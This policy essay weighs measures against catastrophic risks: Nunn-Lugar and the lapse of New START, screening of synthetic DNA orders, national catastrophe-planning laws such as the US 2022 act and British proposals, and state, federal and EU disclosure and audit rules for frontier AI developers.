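Some critics in 1991 doubted that the danger was real. The National Interest's *Warheads and Soviet Chaos* called Soviet warnings of nuclear chaos "disingenuous attempts" to exploit Western fears and get money. At the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Spring (1991), in *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?*, accepted that the breakup raised legitimate concerns about the weapons but complained that Western leaders were using those concerns to justify keeping some central authority in Moscow. Nunn-Lugar partly answered both complaints. It paid for work on weapons rather than supporting the Soviet economy, and Washington could continue it after the central government was gone.

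A longer-lasting objection was that Russia could spend the money it saved on new weapons. This depends on what Russia would have done without American help. If the United States pays $100 million to scrap submarines that Russia would have scrapped itself, Russia has up to $100 million more for its armed forces, but if Russia would have left them to rust, it saves nothing. Leaving them to rust seems more likely in the early 1990s, when thousands of weapons scientists didn't know whether they would be paid, but became less likely as Russia grew richer. The programme often paid American contractors directly, which made it harder for officials to divert the cash but did not stop Russia from saving money on work it had already planned.

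Checking the work was also difficult. The Congressional Research Service (2009) lists long-running debates over whether Russia would let Americans into its weapons facilities, and over the president's power to waive conditions Congress set for the aid.

The hardest objection is that removing Ukraine's nuclear weapons may have made a major war more likely. The Wisconsin Project's *The Soviet Nuclear Breakup* reported that even as the Soviet Union broke up, some Ukrainians saw the weapons as a last guarantee against Russian imperialism, and it warned that sending them to Russia would increase Russia's military dominance. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, attacks that a Ukrainian arsenal might have deterred. But if deterrence had failed, the war would have been between two nuclear powers, and in the meantime a new and poor state would have had to keep thousands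 of warheads safe. Informed people can reasonably disagree about which danger was greater.

The disagreement over who should have had the weapons doesn't weaken the case for guarding them well. Better locks, alarms and transport reduce the risk from terrorists, accidents and local commanders acting alone, and they would have been just as useful in Ukraine as in Russia. Security upgrades can therefore be backed with more confidence than moving warheads from one country to another.

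Cooperation with Russia later ended, and the programme turned elsewhere. Work on biological threats made up nearly 60% of its 2016 budget request, much of that in Southeast Asia and Africa, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. The end of cooperation did not undo the destruction of missiles and submarines. Security upgrades are less permanent, because alarms wear out and guards need training and pay. Russia now has to maintain those upgrades without American help or scrutiny.

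### The end of New START

Limits on arsenals are easier to lose. New START, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side no more than 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also allowed inspections so that each side could check the other's numbers. When the treaty took effect in February 2011, the United States had 1,800 warheads on 882 launchers and Russia had 1,537 on 521, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The United States had to remove 250 warheads. Russia already met both limits, so the treaty mainly restricted what it could add later.

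The two governments extended the treaty in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Russia had offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, explains that Washington did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was expanding its own, and would accept a new agreement only if China joined. A limit that keeps the United States level with Russia leaves it with fewer weapons than Russia and China combined. Whether that makes nuclear war more likely depends on how many weapons it takes to deter two rivals at once, so a limit that both sides once wanted can become contested when a third country builds up its arsenal.

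When New START ended, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. By August, after those six months had passed, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Some Cold War agreements survive, including one from 1971 on preventing accidental nuclear war, but they don't limit the number of weapons.

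Talks have since become more likely, but also more complicated. In October President Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with the Russian and Chinese leaders, and the Kremlin said any future talks would have to take account of British and French weapons, as VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát* reported. France plans to enlarge its arsenal and has stopped publishing its size. In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Their agreement states an intention but does not restore the limits.

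Either side can let a working treaty limit lapse, and restoring it requires both to agree. The 926 missiles that Nunn-Lugar destroyed cannot be brought back, but since February 2026 no treaty has limited how many new ones Russia can deploy.

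## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The Nunn-Lugar programme could put guards around nuclear material because most of it was at known sites. Dangerous viruses are harder to secure because a person may be able to make one instead of stealing it. In 2002, scientists in New York made a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, using a published sequence. Laboratories often order such DNA online from specialist companies. In DNA synthesis screening, these companies check each order and customer before they make or ship anything.

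### What the companies check

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack gives an insider's account of how a company screens orders. The company compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. They may report a suspicious order to the authorities, and they keep records so investigators can trace it later.

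Vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses, so a match does not prove bad intent. Staff have to judge the customer as well as the sequence.

### From voluntary checks to a federal rule

Companies began screening DNA orders before any government told them to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the early 2000s, when the industry wanted to prevent both misuse and badly designed laws. The checks were patchy. In 2006 a Guardian reporter invented a company and ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, to a house in London.

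In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a faster and cheaper way to screen orders without human reviewers. Critics said it would catch less, and the manufacturers dropped it within months. They then founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium with three other firms, and its members agreed that an expert would review every suspicious match. The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and broadened it in 2023.

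The first American requirement came in 2024, when a White House framework limited federally funded researchers to buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers attested to their own screening, and no agency had a method for checking their claims. The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump signed an order giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months, and in the meantime some researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they weren't sure which rules applied.

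The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will verify the screening software and test suppliers with mock orders. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

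The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens gets no federal money. A supplier could screen all its customers, but the policy does not require it to.

Congress could close this gap. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to merge the bill with a House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

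Other governments have gone down different routes. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compare them.

| Place | Measure | Who has to comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026 | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and their suppliers | Taking effect in stages |
| United States | Cotton-Klobuchar bill | All companies selling in the country | Before Congress |
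| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary | Published |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | All companies making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Stalled over its rules on modified organisms |

The European proposal is the strictest of these. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue.

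### How many companies screen, and how well

Outsiders can identify screening at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). The share of suppliers that screen is probably higher, because a company may screen without advertising it. The share of orders screened is probably higher still, because large suppliers screen more consistently than small ones. But researchers interviewed across 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the companies they used.

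Companies that screen orders can still miss dangerous ones. In a test published in 2024, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two colleagues sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for material related to a dangerous influenza virus. Thirty-six were willing to fill them, including 12 members of the industry consortium. The consortium called the study misleading, saying its members had screened correctly and knew the orders were connected with well-known MIT laboratories. Zakaria and colleagues, however, describe the customer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory.

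The result is therefore weak evidence about how suppliers would treat a suspicious stranger, but better evidence about the standards they were applying. If companies filled the orders while following the rules, the rules needed to change.

A study in *Science* in October 2025 tested the software instead. Researchers from Microsoft, DNA suppliers and several other organisations used AI to redesign harmful proteins to look less like known ones, then checked whether screening programs still recognised the genetic sequences. Some programs missed many of them. The team helped develop a software update, and Epstein and colleagues report that the updated screening flagged 97% of the malicious sequences in a second round. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, describe the wider effort, which brought together companies and researchers from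 several fields.

The update shows that developers can repair screening when somebody finds a weakness. But the 3% is a share of one set of test sequences, and results varied between programs in later tests with harder material. New design tools will need new tests, which is one reason NIST's role matters.

Reporting dangerous orders matters as much as detecting them. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders and each of these stops 90% of the dangerous ones. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives roughly these figures as 2030 goals at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. A malicious buyer who picked a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. If he could try three times without consequences, his chance of success would rise from 28% to about 63%, but it would stay at 28% if the first refusal led to an investigation that stopped him. Under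 the new American policy, verified screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

None of these tests shows how many attacks screening has prevented. As with Nunn-Lugar, there is no record of attempts to compare with, and people deterred by the checks leave no evidence of it.

### Why specialists back it

People who want to misuse biology can get advice from many sources, too many for governments to control easily. A design on a computer is harmless until somebody turns it into physical material, and suppliers of synthetic DNA are one of the few points that many projects to misuse biology would have to pass through. Mehta and Hopkins cite work by Sentinel Bio, which examined more than 200 other physical chokepoints and still favoured synthesis screening.

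Specialists also disagree about the size of the danger, but this does little to weaken the case for screening. Epstein and colleagues describe three camps. People who think the risk is high fear that AI will help somebody engineer a pandemic, and they want universal screening. For those who think it is moderate, part of the value of screening is that it protects the industry from liability and from the backlash after a disaster. Those who think it is low call the requirements largely for show, since universities already supervise this kind of research. Even if this last group is right, the main harm from screening is wasted effort, not a greater risk of catastrophe.

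Support for compulsory screening is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists in an open letter asking Congress to require it. They called screening one of the most effective and least restrictive biosecurity measures available, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The AI executives gave up little by signing, since DNA suppliers would do the work. The suppliers' own support is more significant, although large ones may gain if small competitors struggle to comply. Gammack explains the suppliers' support by pointing out that under voluntary rules, a company that turns down a suspicious order may lose the sale to one that never checked. This broad support fits a common view that agreement is easier to reach on biosecurity than on AI.

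### Gaps between countries

A country's screening rule can't stop orders in other countries. NSCEB (2024), an American commission on biotechnology, warned that a US requirement on its own might drive customers and suppliers to countries without one. About 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, and China has no national screening rule.

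Mehta and Hopkins reply that suppliers want American customers. The United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a requirement covering every supplier that sells there could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Some large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, already belong to the industry consortium and say they follow its standards.

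This reply works better for the Senate bill than for the policy now in force, which covers only suppliers with federally funded customers. The reply also applies little to a company that sells only in its own country. ChinaTalk therefore argues for putting screening on the agenda of US-China talks on AI, since neither government has a strong reason to oppose it.

A national screening rule would most likely bring a small benefit even if buyers could evade it by ordering from suppliers abroad that don't screen. A malicious buyer can already order from those suppliers, so the rule removes some of his options and adds none. It might make things worse, as Muehlhauser feared a national rule could for AI, if those suppliers won so much business that they became cheaper and better.

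### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA, with no supplier to check each order. As these machines spread, screening by suppliers will matter less.

The November policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Machines already in laboratories are a harder problem. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't oblige them to. The gap should shrink as old machines wear out. Acting early helps because every machine sold without controls adds to the number that would later need replacing.

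### The cost to research

Screening requires skilled staff, whose wages do not fall when the price of DNA does. Companies have complained for years that screening makes up a growing share of the cost of an order. False alarms delay honest scientists, and under the new American policy one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Esvelt, who supports the policy, expects it to give university biosafety officers a lot of extra work.

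Some of these costs are avoidable. Two non-profit projects already offer free screening software, and with a shared official list, each company would not have to decide for itself what is dangerous. Zakaria and colleagues cite British and European studies that found the benefits of screening can outweigh its costs.

A rough calculation suggests that screening would be worth its cost even if it reduced the risk of a pandemic only slightly. The world market for synthetic DNA is worth about $6 billion a year, so if screening added 2% to that, it would cost about $120 million a year. It would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage by about 1 in 84,000. If screening added 10%, the reduction would have to be about 1 in 17,000. The argument therefore depends much more on whether screening stops anyone at all than on its exact cost.

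The cost of screening could still be too high for small suppliers. If it is, large suppliers will face less competition, and researchers in poorer countries may find DNA harder to get. Joshua and colleagues' goals for 2030 include low cost and little friction for honest customers.

### Lists that teach what is dangerous

To screen well, companies need to know which sequences to look for, but a malicious reader could use a detailed public list to learn where to start. When the US government consulted on its guidance in 2022, many respondents wanted a central database, but some warned against publishing it.

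Companies can check orders against a list they can't read. SecureDNA, a project that began at MIT, compares encrypted orders with an encrypted database, so the customer's designs stay private and nobody can search the database for ideas. Limiting the list to agents the law already regulates also gives away less, because governments publish the names of those agents, but it misses dangers that aren't yet regulated.

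Outside scientists can't easily find errors in a secret list, and a wrongly listed sequence could hold up harmless research. Naming the suppliers that failed tests would put pressure on them to improve, but it would also show malicious buyers where to go, so Joshua and colleagues want disclosures to leave such buyers uncertain about where to order. NIST will maintain the American list and test suppliers, which puts much of the burden on one agency. Drew Endy of Stanford, who welcomed the move to verified screening, doubts that NIST will get enough money for the job.

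### How confident to be

Screening helps on the main views of how an engineered pandemic might come about, though much less on some than on others. It is most useful against individuals and small groups who would have to buy their DNA. A state weapons programme could make its own, and American intelligence agencies have reported biological weapons threats from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea every year since 2022. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter existing organisms without building DNA from scratch. Officials might also decide that screening has solved the problem and neglect vaccines and hospitals, which she thinks need more money.

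There is good evidence on how well screening catches dangerous orders, because researchers can send mock orders and count how many get through. People still disagree, with little evidence to go on, about whether a would-be attacker would give up after a refusal, and whether they would have had the skill to succeed if the order had been filled.

Most of the policy is easy to undo, since a future president can revise it and the text calls for a review at least every four years. But an American administration can also easily leave suppliers without a clear rule, as happened for the 18 months between the order of May 2025 and the new policy, which is an argument for a law. Publishing a detailed list of dangerous sequences, however, could not be undone. People can therefore back compulsory screening with more confidence than any particular decision about what to publish.

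Screening may matter far more than asteroid surveys even if it stops few attacks. If only 1% of Ord's 1-in-30 risk from engineered pandemics came from people who needed to buy synthetic DNA, and screening stopped one in ten of them, screening would remove a risk of about 1 in 30,000. That is about 33 times Ord's estimate for all asteroids and comets, although every number in the calculation is a guess.

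## Laws that make a government plan for global catastrophes

A planning law makes officials estimate the risks of global catastrophes, write down how people would get food and water if normal supplies failed, and rehearse the response. In the United States, these duties come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. Such a law covers many kinds of catastrophe, unlike screening DNA orders, which can stop one kind from starting. Most of the law's benefit would come after a catastrophe had begun.

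### What the American law requires

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (U.S. Senate, 2022) in June 2022. Congress passed a version that December as part of the annual defence bill. This version puts the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge, and requires them to work with officials from across the government, including the Pentagon and NASA.

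Their first task was to report to Congress by 23 December 2023, and they must report again every ten years. The report must estimate the total risk over the next 30 years and forecast whether it will rise or fall in the next ten.

They must also add to the federal disaster plans a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs, which the U.S. Code lists as food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation and health services, and public safety. The strategy must assume that much of the country's infrastructure has failed, that state and local governments barely function, and that the armed forces can't help much.

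FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of adding it, and Congress must receive a report within another year. But the law sets no deadline for the strategy itself, so neither of these deadlines takes effect until officials finish it. The strategy is also narrower than the risk report. It deals with "catastrophic incidents" in the United States, and that term is broad enough to include a severe hurricane.

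### RAND's assessment

Homeland Security and FEMA asked RAND to assess the risks. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) presents the results. It came out after the deadline for the report to Congress, and its findings are not official policy.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data or rigorous modelling | Probably rising, by an unknown amount |
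| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
| Severe pandemic | No figure; natural pandemics will increase | Strong for natural pandemics, little for engineered ones | Rising |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Supervolcano | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Geological record, with gaps | Steady or falling |
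| Asteroid about 3 km wide | One impact in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomy | Steady or falling |

Over 30 years, these rates imply a chance of about 1 in 500 for a supereruption and 1 in 330,000 for the asteroid. Nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe from AI or an engineered pandemic in the same way. Congress wanted an estimate of the total risk, but a total would mean little when estimates for nuclear war alone range from almost zero to over 80%. Willis and colleagues explain in their assessment why they don't focus on probabilities.

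They recommend that governments develop plans when an assessment has adequate evidence behind it. On its own, this advice would delay planning for AI and engineered pandemics, which Ord estimates are the two largest risks. But they also recommend adapting plans to uncertainties that nobody can resolve, which seems the better guide for these two risks.

### What has happened since

It is unclear whether officials have written the strategy. In March 2023, three months after the law passed, FEMA issued its *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), one of the plans the strategy must supplement.

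FEMA also runs a large national exercise every two years. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026), updated in July, describes the recent ones without mentioning the 2022 law. The 2024 exercise simulated a hurricane hitting Hawaii. The current one, which began in April 2026 and ends in 2027, simulates terrorists damaging infrastructure through cyberattacks. Neither scenario is a global catastrophe, although the second tests what happens when infrastructure fails. This doesn't prove that FEMA has ignored the law, since other agencies run exercises too and FEMA keeps its results private.

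FEMA has a mixed record of carrying out an earlier planning law. After Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,600 people in 2005, Congress ordered regular national exercises and a yearly report on the resources needed for a catastrophe. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2013) found that FEMA set up the exercise programme on time and held five national exercises. But FEMA did not issue the first resource report until August 2012, and that report left out the required estimates of what was needed.

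Federal policy is now moving away from one of the 2022 law's main assumptions. In September 2026, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, redefined emergency management as "the strategic coordination of emergency services" (Gardner 2026, *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*). He has also told states to prepare to handle most disasters without federal help, according to *'Batshit Insane'*, a hostile Common Dreams article based on Politico's reporting. The same article cites a FEMA report that found state disaster agencies typically understaffed and underfunded.

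WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) describes a proposal to raise the damage threshold for federal aid by more than 50%. A global catastrophe would exceed any such threshold. The greater danger is that the federal government will keep fewer staff and supplies because it expects the states to cope. The 2022 law requires it to plan for catastrophes that the states can't handle.

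### British proposals

Britain publishes a National Risk Register, a list of the main dangers facing the country. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) found that the register covered nuclear attack but not nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. The register mentioned AI once, in passing. New Zealand keeps its own register secret, which makes omissions like these harder for outsiders to find.

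In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed a broader set of reforms in *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021): a government chief risk officer, a team to look for weaknesses in official plans, one body responsible for preparing for all biological threats, and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA.

The proposals with yearly prices would cost about £53 million a year in total, two-thirds of which would buy computing power for AI safety and other socially useful research. *Future Proof* puts the cost of Covid-19 to Britain in 2020 at over £300 billion. The package would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of another shock that size by about 1 in 5,600.

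Britain has adopted some of these ideas, often in a weaker form. Its guidance on DNA screening is voluntary, and it created a head of resilience rather than a chief risk officer. In its 2023 biological security strategy, the government promised a Biosecurity Leadership Council, which *Future Proof* had proposed, and it has since paid for public computing that AI researchers can use. Covid gave ministers other reasons to act, so the overlap doesn't show how much *Future Proof* influenced them.

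In July 2025 the government published a Resilience Action Plan, which aims to measure how prepared the country is, help households and businesses get ready, and strengthen the public bodies that respond to emergencies. Because these aims are as useful for floods and power cuts as for global catastrophes, the plan is easy to support, but it is difficult to judge as a policy against extreme risks.

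### Why planning laws are popular

People can support a planning law without agreeing on which disaster is likely. Nuclear war, a supereruption and a large asteroid could all darken the sky and ruin harvests, and a plan for feeding people would help after any of them. Boyd and Wilson recommend planning around harmful conditions, such as blocked sunlight or a failed power grid, whatever their cause. *Future Proof* carried endorsements from Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat politicians.

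A less flattering explanation is that these laws require very little of anyone. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254*, the American bill would have created a committee to judge whether the plans for keeping the government running were adequate for each risk. The final law has no such committee or review. It provides no money for food or equipment, and under the U.S. Code, the Secretary gains no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

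The charge is mostly fair for the American law, because officials can satisfy much of the law by writing documents, and the next risk report is not due until about 2033. But the law did produce a public assessment of six very different hazards, and it directed planners to consider failures that ordinary disaster plans leave out. Some of the British proposals would have changed more, because they made named people responsible for a risk.

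### Whether planning helps when disaster comes

Two well-known cases are discouraging. Before Hurricane Katrina, the US government held two large exercises in which senior officials rehearsed responses to terrorist attacks, but the Congressional Research Service notes that agencies were still widely considered unprepared for the hurricane. New Zealand had a pandemic plan before Covid-19, but Boyd and Wilson found that it focused on influenza and that decision-makers had not considered closing the border or running quarantine, the measures that worked best.

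In both cases officials had prepared for a different disaster from the one that came. The preparation may still have helped, since nobody knows how the same officials would have done without a plan. South Korea is a more encouraging example. After an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015, it changed its law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. They could use this power against a virus nobody had yet seen, and they did so within weeks of the first Covid-19 cases.

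Exercises help only if someone fixes the problems they reveal. In 2020 GAO reported that FEMA had no formal way to track the lessons from its exercises. Homeland Security has since set up a system for this, though outsiders can't easily check how well it works.

### Emergency food and seeds

Stockpiling food is harder to justify than writing a plan, because it costs a lot of money and may have a dangerous side effect. Willis and colleagues list it among the ways to improve recovery from a nuclear war. Stored food would keep people alive while the sky was dark, and seeds would let them farm again once the light returned, but a seed vault alone would do little for people starving in the first winter.

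About 225 kilograms of grain contains enough energy to keep an adult alive for a year. For 340 million Americans, that comes to 77 million tonnes, or about $19 billion at $250 a tonne, not counting storage. A three-month supply would cost about $5 billion and allow time to plant hardier crops and give people the grain that now feeds animals. Governments would have to buy gradually, since a sudden purchase could raise food prices for poor people today.

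In the 2019 forum thread, Daniel objected that leaders might fear nuclear war less if they knew their people could eat afterwards. As a simple model, suppose a war would kill 300 million people directly and 2 billion through famine, in line with RAND's description of hundreds of millions and billions. If food stocks prevented 10% of the famine deaths, the toll would fall from 2.3 billion to 2.1 billion. The chance of war would then have to rise by about 10% of its original level to cancel the gain.

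| Reduction due to stocks | Rise in the chance of war that cancels the lives saved | Rise that cancels the cut in existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 28% | 33% |
| 50% | 77% | 100% |

The last column assumes that stocks reduce the chance of a war becoming an existential catastrophe by the same percentage as they reduce famine deaths. In either column, a small stock that saves few people could do net harm if it made leaders even slightly bolder.

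This effect is probably weak in most crises. Stored grain doesn't protect a leader's cities from the first explosions, and a leader willing to lose those cities is unlikely to be deterred by a failed harvest. The effect could be stronger if a leader believed a surprise attack would destroy the enemy's weapons, because famine at home might then be one of the main remaining reasons not to attack. A rival might also mistake a sudden purchase of food for preparation for war. Countries could reduce both dangers by building stocks slowly and openly, and by sharing them so that no side gained an advantage.

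This judgement rests on what leaders are likely to care about, since nobody has measured how food stocks affect decisions about war. The objection does not apply to the benefit of having food stocks after a volcanic eruption, because storing grain does not make eruptions more likely. Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent a supereruption, so the only option is to prepare for its effects.

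Spending a few billion dollars on grain stocks could also take money from prevention, such as pandemic defences or arms control, especially if both came from the same budget. A planning law costs too little to displace much spending, but politicians may treat passing it as proof that they have dealt with the danger. This complacency seems the more likely of the two kinds of moral hazard, and requiring public tests of the plan is a better response than having no plan.

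### How far to trust these measures

Planning for food, water and a working government would help on most views of how a global catastrophe might happen. The main exception is catastrophic AI, for which Willis and colleagues mark response and recovery as "not applicable" because the possible paths and outcomes are too uncertain. Someone who expects AI to leave no survivors would see almost no benefit in a planning law, though the law is unlikely to make that outcome more probable.

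There is better evidence for particular supplies and powers than for plans in general. Inspectors can count the grain in a warehouse and time its delivery to a city, but nobody can fully rehearse the response to several years without a harvest.

All of these measures are easy to undo, since Congress can repeal the law and a government can sell its grain. That limits the harm from a mistake, but a food reserve looks wasteful in every year without a disaster, so later governments will be tempted to shrink it. People can back a modest, shared food reserve with fair confidence. They can be more confident that a law that only requires a plan will do no harm, but they have less reason to expect it to save anyone.

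## Disclosure and audit rules for frontier AI developers

Plans for food and water may be useless after a catastrophe caused by AI, so AI policy concentrates on preventing one. The mildest laws require frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to explain how they manage the risks and to report serious failures. Some laws also require an outside auditor to check what the companies say. Muehlhauser's leading example of a policy that might backfire was tighter AI regulation. Disclosure rules are a light form of such regulation, so they are less likely than stricter rules either to do harm or to prevent a disaster.

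### How the laws grew

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

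Its successor, SB 53, dropped most of these demands. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Senator Scott Wiener amended the bill to follow a report, written by a group of experts Newsom had convened, that emphasised transparency and reporting. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

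SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue over $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and what they will do about them. They must also update the framework every year and send their risk assessments to the state (ZwillGen, 2025). Because the law requires them to follow the framework, California's attorney general can now enforce promises that companies used to make voluntarily.

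DLA Piper (2026) finds California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 very similar, except that Illinois adds an audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and from 2028 it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because companies usually offer the same model across the country.

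In September 2026 California passed two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a process for validating the auditors themselves, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. These duties began in August 2025, and the act set August 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing them. Unlike the American states, the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

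| Measure | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models costing over $100 million | Safety plan, audits, incident reports, ability to shut down | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeats | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish a framework; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
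| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | The same as New York, plus a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk | Test, reduce risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
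| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Frontier developers above set levels of revenue and AI spending | Publish a framework, report incidents, yearly audit | $1 million per violation per day | Before Congress |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | None | First deadline 31 December 2026 |

The state penalties are small for the companies they cover. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns $1 million in about ten minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion. If releasing a model a month early earned the company an extra $1 billion, a $1 million fine would take away only a thousandth of the gain, even if it were sure to be imposed. The state laws therefore depend mostly on companies' concern for their reputation and on what officials and the public do with the information disclosed.

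### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a broad draft law in June 2026 and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how the duties in the July bill would increase with a company's size. Every company that trains a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. This federal test would often cover a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold little, which the states' $500 million revenue test would not.

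The bill's yearly compliance audit shows whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion would also have to retain a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards were good enough. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours about a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

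The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. An order based on a preliminary finding would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order. Defying the order would cost the company up to $10 million a day.

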